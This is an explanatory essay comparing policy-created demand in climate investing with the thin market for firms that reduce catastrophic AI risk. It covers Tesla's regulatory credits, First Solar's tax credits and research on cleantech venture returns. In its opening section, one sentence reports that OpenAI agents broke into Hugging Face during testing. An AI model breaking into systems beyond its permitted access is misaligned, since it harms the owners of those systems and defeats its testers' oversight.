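# Policy-created demand in climate investing and the missing market for reducing catastrophic AI risk

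## What does it mean for a policy to create customers?

Climate investing means putting private money into companies whose products cut greenhouse gas emissions, such as makers of batteries, solar equipment or low-carbon cement. Many of these companies sell to customers who would not buy at the market price without government intervention. Governments can intervene with a subsidy, a mandate backed by a fine, or a carbon price, which is a tax or tradable permit that makes emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Policy-created demand consists of purchases that happen only because of such a measure, a public contract or a liability rule.

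AI safety companies are for-profit firms that sell testing, auditing, monitoring, security or insurance to reduce harm from AI. Some work on catastrophic AI risk, the risk that an AI system contributes to mass casualties or very large damage. The comparison with climate investing is that climate ventures have buyers largely because of policy, while firms that reduce catastrophic AI risk mostly lack buyers because the equivalent policy is missing or very new.

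Both halves of the claim are open to dispute. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* sees little reason to think that profitable safety-focused businesses are impossible. *Why AI safety should be for profit* points to cybersecurity, where a large industry grew as breaches became expensive, though it also expects AI policy to speed up the same change in AI. The market may also be changing in response to events. METR, an AI evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being tested in July. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that commercial incentives for serious safety work were quite low until then and are now significantly higher. Although this argument is about incentives and doesn't measure spending, it is a reason to test the claim before relying on it.

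### Harms that the price leaves out

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Fuel is the standard climate example. When a cement maker buys and burns coal, the carbon dioxide warms the climate for everyone else. Fuel prices leave out that harm, and the market does not correct this by itself, as Kaufmann explains in work on using markets against climate change.

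Gabriel Weil, a law professor who worked on carbon taxes before turning to AI, described the AI version of this problem in an interview with Filan (2024), *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. OpenAI sells a product to a customer, and the product may harm someone else. For example, if a customer used a model to shut down a power grid, the households that lost power would have had no part in the sale. Neither the seller nor the buyer pays for that risk, so the price does not reflect it.

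Preventing such harm has the opposite problem, because the benefit escapes the person who pays for it. A public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate as an example and argue that much of AI safety behaves the same way. A company that makes its models safer pays the whole bill, while its rivals and the rest of the world share the protection. Each company can therefore hope to ride free on the others. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh, in a lecture that appeared as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), wrote the gap as an inequality:

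MSB(M) > MPB(M)

Here M is the effort put into preventing a catastrophe, MSB is the value to society of one more unit of that effort, and MPB is the value of that unit to whoever provides it.

Companies can still sell safety work. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the public good from the tools that help provide it, and a seller can withhold many of those tools from people who do not pay. An auditor can refuse to start without a fee, and a software firm can require a licence for its monitoring system. But they cannot charge the public for the lower chance of disaster, so they have to find a customer whose own gain from the tool is worth its full price.

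### The buyer's rule

A customer buys when

private benefit + subsidy + avoided tax or penalty ≥ price

An example with invented numbers shows how policy affects this calculation. A cement plant can lease a cleaner process for $1 million a year. Each year, the process would save the owner $400,000 in fuel and prevent 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. If each tonne does $100 of harm, people outside the plant would gain $1 million a year. The total benefit would be $1.4 million a year, which is more than the $1 million cost, so society would be better off if the owner leased the process. But the owner receives only the fuel savings and would lose $600,000 a year, so the owner doesn't lease it.

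| Policy (all figures invented, $ thousand a year) | Private benefit | Subsidy | Avoided tax or fine | Total | Price | Sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 | No |
| Subsidy of $70 per tonne prevented | 400 | 700 | 0 | 1,100 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Mandate with an $800,000 yearly fine | 400 | 0 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Carbon price of $50 per tonne | 400 | 0 | 500 | 900 | 1,000 | No |
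| Carbon price of $100 per tonne | 400 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 | Yes |

The seller of the process makes the same sale under each policy, but different people pay for it. Taxpayers fund the subsidy, while the plant and its customers bear the cost of the mandate and the carbon price. A weak version of a policy may create no customers. This owner won't buy until the carbon price reaches $60 a tonne. If inspectors catch only half of the plants that break the mandate, the expected fine falls from $800,000 to $400,000, the total drops to $800,000, and the owner doesn't buy.

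A policy can also create customers for something that costs more than it is worth. Suppose the process cost $1.6 million but was worth only $1.4 million to everyone together. The owner wouldn't buy it under a carbon price of $100, because that price equals the harm and so makes the owner weigh the same costs and benefits as society. A fine of $1.3 million would make the owner buy it anyway.

Not every subsidised sale counts as policy-created demand. A plant with more expensive fuel might save $1.1 million a year and buy without any policy. If its owner also collects the subsidy, the seller records a subsidised customer who would have bought anyway.

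Public purchasing can also create customers. A government can be the buyer itself, and unlike a cement plant it has reason to count the benefit to its citizens as its own. It can also attach conditions to what it buys. If a state bought cement only from plants that used the cleaner process, and the contract brought a plant's owner $700,000 in profit, that profit would add to the owner's private benefit from the process, and the owner would buy it. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, describes the same approach for AI, in which public bodies make assurance (evidence that somebody has tested and reviewed a system) a condition of purchase and private buyers then follow.

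Liability works through the avoided penalty. Suppose the cleaner process also cuts the yearly chance of a toxic leak from 2% to 1%, and the victims of a leak could win $80 million in court. The owner then avoids $800,000 a year in expected damages if courts would hold the owner liable and the owner could pay. This is the same amount as the fine in the table.

### Who compares AI safety with climate policy

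Most people who compare AI risk with climate change start from the market failure the two share and disagree about the remedy. The Australian Treasury lecture says that spending on AI capability yields private gains while spending on safety yields mostly social ones, and that this leads to the same free-riding between countries that has held up climate negotiations. *Adam Smith meets AI doomers* likewise treats the danger as a form of global pollution that no country can deal with alone. The need for international cooperation makes the risk harder to reduce, but it is less of an obstacle to creating customers, because a single large jurisdiction can require companies within its reach to buy something.

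Weil supports carbon taxes but thinks a tax is the wrong tool for AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government knows what to tax, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne, so lawsuits work badly. He told Filan that the reverse is true of AI. A specific system is likely to harm specific people, who know whom to sue, but it is harder to know what to tax, because two models of the same size may carry very different risks depending on how careful their makers were. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes the same argument.

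Filan doubted that externalities explain the whole problem. A company might underinvest in safety because it misjudges a danger that would ruin the company too. In terms of the buyer's rule, such a company underestimates both its own benefit from safety and the damages it might owe, and a liability rule cannot correct those estimates. Weil conceded that liability alone would not solve this problem and proposed requiring insurance as well, so that a more cautious party has to estimate the risk itself.

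Yonathan Arbel, also a law professor, would rather add to the subsidy term. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for customers who choose AI services with a safety certificate, modeled on American energy-efficiency credits, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their appliances and cars. AI safety is harder to measure than energy efficiency. A meter can record an appliance's electricity use, but Arbel himself cites studies in which scores on safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is. His leading example, seat belts, also fits catastrophic risk poorly. Ford's seat belts failed to win it customers in 1956, but Volvo built a famous brand on safety after 1959. A seat belt protects the person who pays for it, whereas most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not the AI company's customers.

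Solar panels cost roughly 400 times as much in 1975 as they did in about 2023, by which time solar power was cheaper than coal. Clean technology can thus reach a point where the private benefit covers the price and the policy is no longer needed. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a Second Thoughts blog post from about 2023 that makes this comparison, predicts that safe AI will probably never be cheaper than unsafe AI. If that is right, demand for protection against catastrophe would need policy behind it indefinitely, and an investor could not count on an ordinary market eventually replacing the policy. The prediction is weaker for products that also make an AI system more reliable, because the system's owner benefits from them directly.

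Second Thoughts also notes that companies often neglect insulation that would save them money, out of ignorance or caution. The prospect of savings therefore does not guarantee a sale, and incentives may need to be backed by a mandate. Carbon pricing was elegant but hard to pass, and most progress came from a patchwork of standards, rebates and subsidies. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that AI policy could join carbon prices among the good ideas that the US federal government has never adopted. It describes AI as "climate change on steroids", with the danger years away instead of decades, and finds that without federal rules no AI company has an incentive to slow down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI involves more varied actors and sharper immediate competition than climate, so it may need new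 institutions.

### What venture investors need from demand

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and usually have about ten years to sell those shares and return the money to their own backers. Many of the companies fail, so a few very large successes have to make up for the rest. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, owns a tenth of each when it is sold, and aims to turn its $100 million into $300 million. If twelve companies fail outright and six return $7.5 million each, or $45 million together, the other two must return the remaining $255 million, so each must sell for nearly $1.3 billion. The fund cannot know in advance which two will succeed, so it considers whether each company could grow that large. That depends on how many customers will exist several years from now and, where policy creates the customers, on whether the policy will last. IAPS's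 *Assuring Growth*, a report on the British market for AI assurance technology, lists weak current demand for some of these products among the risks to investors.

A policy that creates revenue doesn't necessarily create profit, or returns on the scale a venture fund needs, though people often confuse the three. The cement example shows the difference, again with invented numbers. Suppose a mandate leads 1,000 plants to lease the cleaner process, which costs $600,000 a year per plant to supply. If one company holds the patents and charges $1 million per plant, it makes a profit of $400 million a year. At a valuation of ten times yearly profit, it is worth $4 billion, and the fund's 10% stake alone exceeds the target for the whole fund. If ten companies instead offer equally good versions to the same 1,000 plants under the same mandate, competition pushes the price down to $650,000. Each company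 then serves 100 plants, takes in $65 million a year and keeps $5 million. Each is worth $50 million, so the fund only gets back the $5 million it invested.

Something like this happened in clean energy. In a 2022 paper, the economists Van den Heuvel and Popp studied 150,000 American start-ups to find out why venture investors had lost so much on the cleantech boom of the 2000s. They put most of the blame on weak demand after the United States failed to pass a national climate policy. But they also found that clean energy start-ups were significantly less likely than software or biotech companies to become the rare huge successes that funds depend on. One company's renewable electricity is much like another's, patents protect less of the business, and the product does not become more useful as more people buy it, so competitors move in and margins stay thin. Tesla, by contrast, had a brand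 and a distinctive car, as well as regulatory credits it sold to rival carmakers, and it returned 20 times the invested capital when it went public in 2010. Van den Heuvel and Popp want governments to strengthen demand first, for instance with a carbon tax, and then to invest public money in the clean energy start-ups that would still struggle to attract private funds.

Laws that require AI developers to hire outside safety auditors most directly create revenue for those auditors. An auditor's profit also depends on how many competitors the law allows and on whether clients can tell good work from adequate work. Even a profitable auditor would suit a venture fund only if it had far more buyers than the handful of companies that train the most capable models, or a product that the many ordinary businesses using AI would also pay for.

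## How much of climate companies' income depends on policy?

Climate companies' accounts rarely separate policy-created demand from other sales. Tesla is a partial exception because it separately reports its sales of regulatory credits, which are tradable certificates earned for beating a legal standard. The *Revenue Recognition* note in Tesla's annual report for 2025 lists $1.99 billion of credit sales out of $94.8 billion in total revenue. Credit sales were 2% of revenue, but they equalled more than half of Tesla's net profit of about $3.8 billion.

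### How Tesla earns credits and why rivals buy them

US fuel-economy rules set a number of miles per gallon that each carmaker's fleet has to reach on average. Until 2025, a carmaker that fell short owed a penalty of about $17 for every tenth of a mile per gallon, multiplied by the number of vehicles it had sold. Suppose a carmaker sold a million cars that averaged 2 miles per gallon too few. Its penalty would be

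20 tenths × $17 × 1,000,000 cars = $340 million

Tesla sells only electric cars, whose official ratings are far above the target, so it earns surplus credits every year. If it offered this rival enough credits to cover the shortfall for $250 million, the rival would save $90 million compared with paying the penalty. The rival would buy the credits only to avoid the penalty, so their private benefit in the buyer's rule from the previous section is zero.

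Tesla would have built and sold the cars anyway, and it describes the credits in its annual report as having "negligible incremental costs", so nearly all the credit revenue is profit before tax.

Other rules create credits in much the same way. California required carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles or buy credits from companies that had sold more than their share. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited greenhouse gases from new cars. The European Union fines carmakers €95 per car for each gram of carbon dioxide per kilometre above their limit, and a carmaker can avoid the fine by paying Tesla to have the two companies' fleets averaged together.

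The table combines figures from Tesla (2026), the company's report for the first quarter of 2026, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

| Quarter ($ million) | Credit revenue | Operating income | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 595 | 399 | 409 |
| Q2 2025 | 439 | 923 | 1,172 |
| Q3 2025 | 417 | 1,624 | 1,373 |
| Q4 2025 | 542 | 1,409 | 840 |
| Q1 2026 | 380 | 941 | 477 |
| Q2 2026 | 146 | 398 | 1,114 |

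Credits mattered even more when Tesla was younger. In 2020, it made its first annual profit, $721 million, and sold $1.58 billion of credits.

### What happened when the penalty fell to zero

In July 2025 a US budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, cut the penalty for violating the fuel-economy standard to zero but left the standard in place. The rival in the example would still be violating the standard but would owe nothing, so it would have no reason to pay Tesla. A month earlier, Congress had revoked California's permission to enforce its zero-emission quota. Michigan Public (2026) described the combined effect of the Trump administration's changes as the loss of a key revenue stream for Tesla.

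The damage appeared first in Tesla's contracts. At the end of 2024, rivals had agreed to buy about $4.7 billion of credits under contracts lasting more than a year. A year later the figure was $841 million, and Tesla named the budget law as one cause of the fall. Tesla sold $1.99 billion of credits during 2025, so even if all of them went to customers with long contracts, at least $1.8 billion of expected sales had disappeared or lost value. In the first three months of 2026, contracted sales fell by another $538 million, to $303 million. Tesla sold only $380 million of credits in that period, so deliveries again can't explain the whole fall.

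In July 2025 the analyst Colin Langan forecast that Tesla's income from zero-emission credits would end in the third quarter, cutting its total credit income in half (Wccftech, 2025). He expected greenhouse-gas and European credits to survive, but thought the greenhouse-gas credits would lose value as the EPA loosened its limits. In October, Garrett Nelson of CFRA Research still saw "major questions" about how the new laws would affect the credit market and Tesla's earnings (Fortune, 2025).

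Tesla's credit revenue fell by almost exactly half, as Langan had predicted, but about six months late. Third-quarter revenue in 2025 was $417 million, which Transport Topics' *Tesla Profit Misses Target Despite Record Q3 Sales Surge* called only slightly below the quarter before, and fourth-quarter revenue was higher. The fall came in 2026, when the EPA also repealed its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles. Tesla sold $526 million of credits in the first half of that year, against $1,034 million in the first half of 2025. Sales in the second quarter alone were down by two-thirds, so Langan's forecast may turn out to have been too optimistic.

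A company's latest results may not yet show the effect of losing a policy, because sales already under contract can continue for several quarters after the demand behind them has gone. Tesla, for example, began 2026 with contracts under which it expected to sell $738 million of credits within twelve months.

Tesla's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what it sells) rose from $3.88 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $4.75 billion a year later, even though its credit revenue fell by $293 million. Operating income fell over the same period, mainly because Tesla spent $1.4 billion more on research, administration and other operating expenses. Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026) lists lower credit revenue, AI spending and stock-based pay among the causes of a fall in operating income from $1.62 billion to $718 million in the third quarter of 2026. Even if credit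 revenue had dropped from $417 million to nothing, it would have accounted for less than half of that fall.

### First Solar and a subsidy for each watt

First Solar, the largest American maker of solar panels, depends on a subsidy paid to manufacturers rather than customers. Since 2023 the US government has given companies a tax credit for each solar component they make in the country and sell. A finished panel earns 7 cents per watt of capacity, and the cells and wafer inside it earn additional credits. Most manufacturers buy some of these parts from abroad, but First Solar makes its panels from start to finish in one factory, so it can claim about 17 cents per watt in total. It sells the panels for roughly 30 cents per watt, so the credit is worth more than half of what the customer pays.

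The credit reduces a company's tax bill. First Solar earns far more in credits than it owes in tax, and the law lets it sell the surplus to other companies. In 2023 it agreed to sell up to $700 million of credits to Fiserv, a payments company, for 96 cents on the dollar. First Solar subtracts the credits from its production costs in its accounts, so they do not appear in its revenue.

In 2024 the credits came to about $1 billion, equal to more than three-quarters of the company's net profit of about $1.3 billion. That was a higher share than at Tesla in 2025. The credit for solar components is scheduled to shrink from 2030 and end after 2032.

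### Why credits divided by profit is a poor measure

It is tempting to read these percentages as the share of profit that each company would lose if the policy ended. For Tesla in 2025, the calculation would be

$1,993 million ÷ $3,794 million = 53%

One problem with comparing credit revenue to net profit is that credit revenue is measured before tax and net profit after it. Tesla's tax bill in 2025 was about 27% of its pre-tax income. At that rate, losing all the credits would have cut its net profit by about $1.45 billion, or 38%. The correction is much smaller for First Solar, because companies do not pay tax on the proceeds from selling their manufacturing tax credits.

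The ratio of credit revenue to net profit also changes for reasons unrelated to credits. In the first quarter of 2025, Tesla's credit revenue was 145% of its net profit. Without the credits it would have roughly broken even, since its pre-tax income was $589 million and its credit revenue was $595 million. By the second quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to 13%. Some of that drop reflects lower credit sales, but net profit that quarter also included $590 million of other income from outside the company's operations, compared with a loss of $535 million in the same category a quarter earlier.

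A larger difficulty is that the ratio assumes that nothing else would change. What a company would lose is

profit with the policy − profit it would have earned without the policy

and nobody can look up the second number. Without credits Tesla might have charged more for its cars, since each extra car it sold also brought in credits, and it may have cut prices to sell more of them. Its rivals would have changed their behaviour too. Some of them sold electric cars at a loss because they would otherwise have had to buy more credits or pay penalties. When the penalties end, those rivals can stop, which leaves Tesla with fewer competitors for the customers who still want an electric car. Both effects would make the true loss smaller than the lost credits. First Solar might have made more of its panels in Asia without the tax credit, at a lower cost than in the United States, so it would probably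 not have lost the full $1 billion either.

Credit figures can also understate how much income depends on policy, because some policies raise profits without appearing as credits. In 2024 solar panels sold for around 10 cents per watt on the world market. First Solar could charge about three times as much in the United States, partly because tariffs kept out cheaper imports. If the tariffs and the tax credit had ended together, the company could have lost more than the value of the credits. Tesla's reported credit revenue likewise leaves out the $7,500 tax credit that American buyers of electric cars could claim until September 30, 2025.

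The end of that subsidy gives some idea of how many sales it caused. American sales of electric cars rose sharply in the summer of 2025 as buyers hurried to claim the credit, then dropped, according to Michigan Public. Tesla's worldwide deliveries also fell, from 497,000 in the third quarter to 418,000 in the fourth and 358,000 in early 2026, but they recovered to 480,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and 487,000 in the third. So some of the summer buyers would have bought a car anyway and did so early. The recovery doesn't show that Americans buy as many Teslas without the subsidy, because the company set sales records in spring 2026 in South Korea, Australia and several other countries, some of which have their own subsidies.

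### A carbon price and a paper mill

A carbon price may not appear in the accounts of the company that benefits from it. Under the EU's emissions trading system, power stations and large factories have to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the total number of allowances, and companies trade them. In 2025 the price ranged from about €60 to €90 a tonne.

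A paper mill that has to replace a gas boiler could install an industrial heat pump instead. Burning gas emits about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy released. The other numbers in this example are invented. Gas costs €30 per MWh and the boiler turns 90% of the gas's energy into useful heat, so each MWh of heat costs €33 in fuel and causes 0.22 tonnes of emissions. The heat pump uses electricity at €100 per MWh and delivers 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, so its heat costs €40 per MWh. It also costs €8 more per MWh of heat than the boiler to buy and install.

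| Carbon price | Gas boiler (€ per MWh of heat) | Heat pump (€ per MWh of heat) | The mill chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 48 | Gas boiler |
| €60 a tonne | 47 | 48 | Gas boiler |
| €90 a tonne | 53 | 48 | Heat pump |

The mill switches from gas when the carbon price reaches about €66 a tonne. The EU gives many factories some of their allowances free, but this need not change the mill's decision, because a mill that stops burning gas can sell the allowances it no longer needs.

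In this example, prices varied enough within a single year to produce both answers. A heat pump lasts fifteen years or more, so the mill has to guess the carbon price over that whole period, and the company selling the heat pump has to hope that its customers guess high. If the sale goes through, the seller records it as ordinary customer revenue, and an investor couldn't tell from the accounts that it depended on an allowance price.

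As with the cement plant in the previous section, higher fuel prices could make the purchase worthwhile without any policy. In this case, gas would have to rise above €43 per MWh, and European prices were far above that for much of 2022.

### Products that outgrew their subsidies

Solar panels are the strongest evidence that climate companies can find customers without policy. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91% of the large renewable power projects completed in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels that year, a huge amount for the size of its grid. Much of the demand came from households and factories wanting to avoid expensive and unreliable grid electricity. Policy still played some part, because the country paid panel owners for the surplus power they sent to the grid.

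But panels became this cheap partly because governments had paid for them when they were expensive. From 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of solar panels a price well above the market rate for twenty years. Other countries copied the scheme, and manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories to meet the demand. The price of panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the world's total production has doubled. If that pattern holds, the price after *n* doublings is

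starting price × 0.8ⁿ

and ten doublings bring it down to about 11% of where it started. A subsidy that pays for the early doublings can therefore create customers long after it ends. The pattern alone doesn't prove that the subsidies caused the fall, since research and cheaper materials also lowered costs. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) tried to separate these causes for the years from 1980 to 2012, and attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market.

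Batteries followed a similar path. BloombergNEF, a research firm, put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, about a tenth of the 2010 price. Makers of phones and laptops paid for much of the early development without any climate policy, and subsidies and quotas for electric cars later expanded production much further.

Tesla's order book contains both demand created by policy and demand that depends on it less. Its contracted credit sales shrank from $4.7 billion to $303 million, while its energy business, which mostly sells large batteries to electricity companies, had $10.4 billion of long-term orders at the end of 2025 and $10.2 billion three months later. A battery stores power when it is cheap and releases it when it is expensive, so it earns money for its owner whether or not anyone is fined for emissions. However, American buyers of these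 batteries can still claim a tax credit, and Tesla warns that changes in government incentives or tariffs could affect the price of these orders or its ability to fulfil them.

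## Do venture investors follow climate policy?

Venture funding for clean energy in the United States grew while Congress seemed likely to limit carbon emissions, and it shrank after that effort failed in 2010. Investors may have been responding to the customers they expected policy to create. But the financial crisis, cheap shale gas and a flood of Chinese solar panels hit clean energy companies in the same few years, and any of these could have driven investors away.

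### The boom of 2006 to 2011

Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, reconstructed the boom from public records of individual deals. Clean energy startups raised $1.75 billion from venture funds in 2006 and more than $5 billion in 2008, but only $2 billion in 2013. From 2006 to 2011 the funds invested about $25 billion and lost more than half of it. A startup's Series A is its first large round of venture capital, after small "seed" investments. More than 90% of the clean energy companies that raised a Series A after 2007 failed to return even the money their Series A investors had put in.

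These companies had government support. Congress created tax credits for renewable energy in 2005, the stimulus of 2009 to 2011 added more than $100 billion in grants, loans and tax incentives, and Germany paid generously for solar power throughout the decade. Solyndra, which made solar panels out of glass tubes, went bankrupt despite $500 million in federal loan guarantees. Subsidies encouraged people to buy solar panels, but not Solyndra's in particular, and Chinese factories sold ordinary silicon panels for less.

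Gaddy and colleagues thought that most of the companies would have failed whatever the economy did, because they needed too much money for too long. Venture funds like to sell a company within three to five years of a major investment. A startup with a new solar material might need longer than that to get the science right, and might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on factories before anyone knew whether the technology worked. It then had to compete on price with coal, gas or silicon panels. Companies developing new materials, chemicals or processes returned about a sixth of the money invested, and those combining existing hardware in new ways returned a twentieth. Energy software companies returned about three and a half times the investment, although a few winners account for much of that. Clean energy companies that raised a Series A in 2010 earned their investors 45% a year if Nest,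 the maker of a smart thermostat, is included, and lost 23% a year if it isn't.

Medical startups also need a lot of money and time, yet they did better. Gaddy and colleagues attribute this to large drug companies, which buy startups whose drugs have passed early trials but are still years from sale. Energy companies rarely did anything similar. Shell announced in 2009 that it would stop investing in wind and solar, and BP left the solar business in 2011.

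### Was capital the problem?

Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, tested the capital explanation in two ways. They used records from Crunchbase, a commercial database, on 149,358 companies founded in the United States between 2000 and 2020. About 135,000 were in information technology, 9,300 in biotech and 5,200 in clean energy or electric vehicles.

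Their first hypothesis was that if capital needs were the main problem, energy startups that needed less capital should have done better. Companies that sell energy software or smart sensors needed less. Those that reached an exit (a sale or stock market listing that lets investors cash in) had raised $49.6 million on average after their Series A, about as much as information technology companies. Other clean energy startups had raised $94.2 million.

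For a while the digital companies did better. Those that raised a Series A up to 2013 were about as likely to reach an exit as startups in biotech or information technology. After 2014 their exit rate fell to the low level of the rest of clean energy, and investors lost interest. About 25% of the digital energy startups founded in 2011 raised a Series A, compared with just over 5% of those founded in 2016 and 2017.

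The second hypothesis was that if capital was unusually scarce in clean energy, funds could back only the best companies and would leave other good ones unfunded. The companies they backed should then outperform the rest by a wider margin than in other industries. In information technology, startups with a Series A were 39 percentage points more likely to reach an exit than startups without one. In biotech the margin was 28 points. In non-digital clean energy it was 11 points, and for companies founded from 2010 onwards it was too small to distinguish from zero. Van den Heuvel and Popp concluded that investors were not "leaving money on the table".

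The second result is only weak evidence against Gaddy and colleagues. They thought that clean energy companies made poor venture investments, not that investors were missing good ones, and if they were right, one would expect a narrow margin. The first result is harder for them to explain, because the digital companies lost their advantage even though their capital needs stayed low. Biotech also suggests that high capital needs alone do not deter investors. Its startups raised $80.4 million on average after their Series A, not far below non-digital clean energy startups, and investors kept backing them. This may be because drug companies are eager to buy startups, but a shortage of buyers for energy startups could itself be a result of weak demand. Van den Heuvel and Popp expect that a carbon price would make energy startups more attractive to acquire.

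### The Senate race that ended the carbon market

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have set up a national market in carbon permits. Democrats had 60 of the 100 Senate seats, just enough to stop Republicans from blocking the bill. Senator Ted Kennedy died that August, and in January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won his Massachusetts seat. That gave Republicans 41 senators, enough to block the bill.

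Brown's win gave researchers a natural experiment because it changed what investors could expect from climate policy without changing the startups. Under their third hypothesis, Van den Heuvel and Popp predicted two effects. The first was that venture funds would back fewer clean energy companies. Clean energy companies made up 4.9% of the startups that raised their first Series A in the nine months before the vote, and 3.7% in the nine months after it.

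That is a fall of about a quarter, but only about 35 clean energy startups raised a first Series A in the whole period. If the total number of startups raising money was similar before and after the vote, the number in clean energy fell from roughly 20 to 15. A fair coin tossed 35 times will give a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the fall alone is weak evidence that investors reacted to the vote.

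The second prediction was that clean energy startups that raised money just before the vote would do worse than those that raised it just after, even though both groups faced the same market after the vote. Investors who expect a carbon market will back some companies that can succeed only if there is one, and they should stop backing such companies once they no longer expect it.

A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead here, because the economy was also recovering from the financial crisis. Van den Heuvel and Popp therefore used information technology startups to estimate how much the general economy had changed startups' prospects, and subtracted that change from the one in clean energy. This method is called difference-in-differences:

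effect = (clean energy before − clean energy after) − (information technology before − information technology after)

The comparison covers startups that raised their Series A within six months of the vote. In information technology, startups that did so before the vote were 3.6 percentage points more likely to raise another round of venture capital than those that did so after it. In clean energy, the earlier startups were 37.9 points less likely. The estimated effect is the difference between these two figures, −37.9 − 3.6 = −41.5 points.

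| Outcome for clean energy startups that raised money before the vote | Six months either side | Nine months either side |
|---|---|---|
| Raised another round | −41.5 points (significant) | −25.2 points (not significant) |
| Reached an exit | −5.3 points (not significant) | +16.3 points (not significant) |
| Listed on the stock market | −7.6 points (not significant) | −9.1 points (weakly significant) |
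| Returned at least five times the investment | −9.0 points (weakly significant) | −11.0 points (significant) |

"Significant" here means that chance alone would produce a result this large less than one time in twenty, and "weakly significant" means less than one time in ten. The follow-on funding result is large, but its margin of error runs from about −2 to −81 points in the six-month window and includes zero in the nine-month window. The exit result changes direction between the two windows.

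The results on investors' returns are more consistently significant, but they depend on sale prices that companies seldom disclose. Eleven of the 35 clean energy startups reached an exit, and van den Heuvel and Popp had actual prices for only three. When they counted companies that returned five times the investment, they assumed that no exit with an undisclosed price had done so. This is reasonable, since investors like to advertise their successes, but one or two mistakes would matter in a group this small.

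The method also assumes that nothing else changed the prospects of clean energy startups, relative to information technology startups, around the same time. The Copenhagen climate summit had failed a month before the vote, but that was also bad news about climate policy, so it fits the argument even though Brown didn't cause it. Falling prices for gas and Chinese solar panels are more of a problem, because they could have made investors pickier about clean energy without any change in climate policy.

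Van den Heuvel and Popp also have evidence for weak demand that doesn't depend on this one event. Clean energy's share of all American venture rounds fell from more than 8% in 2008 to about 3% between 2016 and 2020, and US environmental policy stopped getting much stricter after 2009. But a slow decline over a decade has many possible causes, which is why they wanted a natural experiment.

The carbon market had never opened, so investors had no existing customers to lose in January 2010. They had invested based on a forecast of what Congress would do, and anyone betting on future AI law would be doing the same.

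### Customers without large winners

Clean energy might not have been a good business for venture funds even with good demand. Van den Heuvel and Popp found that 1.6% of clean energy startups returned at least ten times their Series A investors' money, compared with 2.1% in information technology and 2.6% in biotech. Among startups that raised their Series A in the same year and state, the gap between non-digital clean energy and information technology was about two percentage points.

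The difference is clearer among the biggest winners. The best clean energy investment in the data, the energy software company Opower, returned 56 times the money invested, while 36 information technology companies and three biotech companies returned more than 100 times. Clean energy startups were also about two percentage points less likely than information technology startups to exit at a value above $1 billion. In the first section's example of a venture fund, each of the two winners had to reach roughly that value.

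So demand may be necessary but not sufficient for venture investment. Van den Heuvel and Popp can't settle the question because nobody has observed an American clean energy market in which polluters pay for the harm they cause. They expect that a carbon price would raise average returns, but that many companies would still sell much the same thing as their competitors.

These figures measure a company's value on the day it exits, and that value may not last. Nikola, a maker of electric trucks, was worth 125 times what its Series A investors had put in when it went public in 2020, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

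Clean energy and electric vehicle startups that received government funding in their first two years were 21 percentage points more likely to raise a Series A, but those that raised one were no more likely to reach an exit than other companies at the same stage. The grants seem to have helped startups prove that their technology worked, but not find customers for it.

### Policy news and venture funding

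In *Heard the news?*, Noailly, Nowzohour and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general pattern beyond the single event of Brown's election. They trained software to recognise articles about environmental policy in ten American newspapers, counted them monthly from 1981 to 2019, and compared the count with the funding records of 35,637 startups.

In an average quarter, a clean technology startup had a 6.2% chance of raising venture capital. When the amount of policy news doubled, its chance in the next quarter was higher by

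(0.0253 − 0.0054) × ln 2 ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points, which is an increase of nearly a quarter. The first number is the additional link between policy news and funding for clean technology startups, the second is the slightly negative link for other startups, and ln 2 (about 0.69) represents a doubling.

News about climate change itself made no difference to clean technology funding after accounting for news about policy. News about renewable energy policy was also associated with more funding for renewable energy startups, but had no clear link to funding for fossil fuel startups. Investors' interest in future customers would explain this pattern better than a general enthusiasm for anything green.

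Noailly and colleagues are cautious about calling this cause and effect. Growing public concern could lead politicians to propose laws and consumers to buy electric cars, and investors might be responding to the consumers rather than the laws. Newspapers can also write more about policy when policy hasn't changed. To address this, they used the number of enforcement staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency to pick out the part of the news that reflected actual policy. The link to funding remained, though public concern could still be driving both policy and funding.

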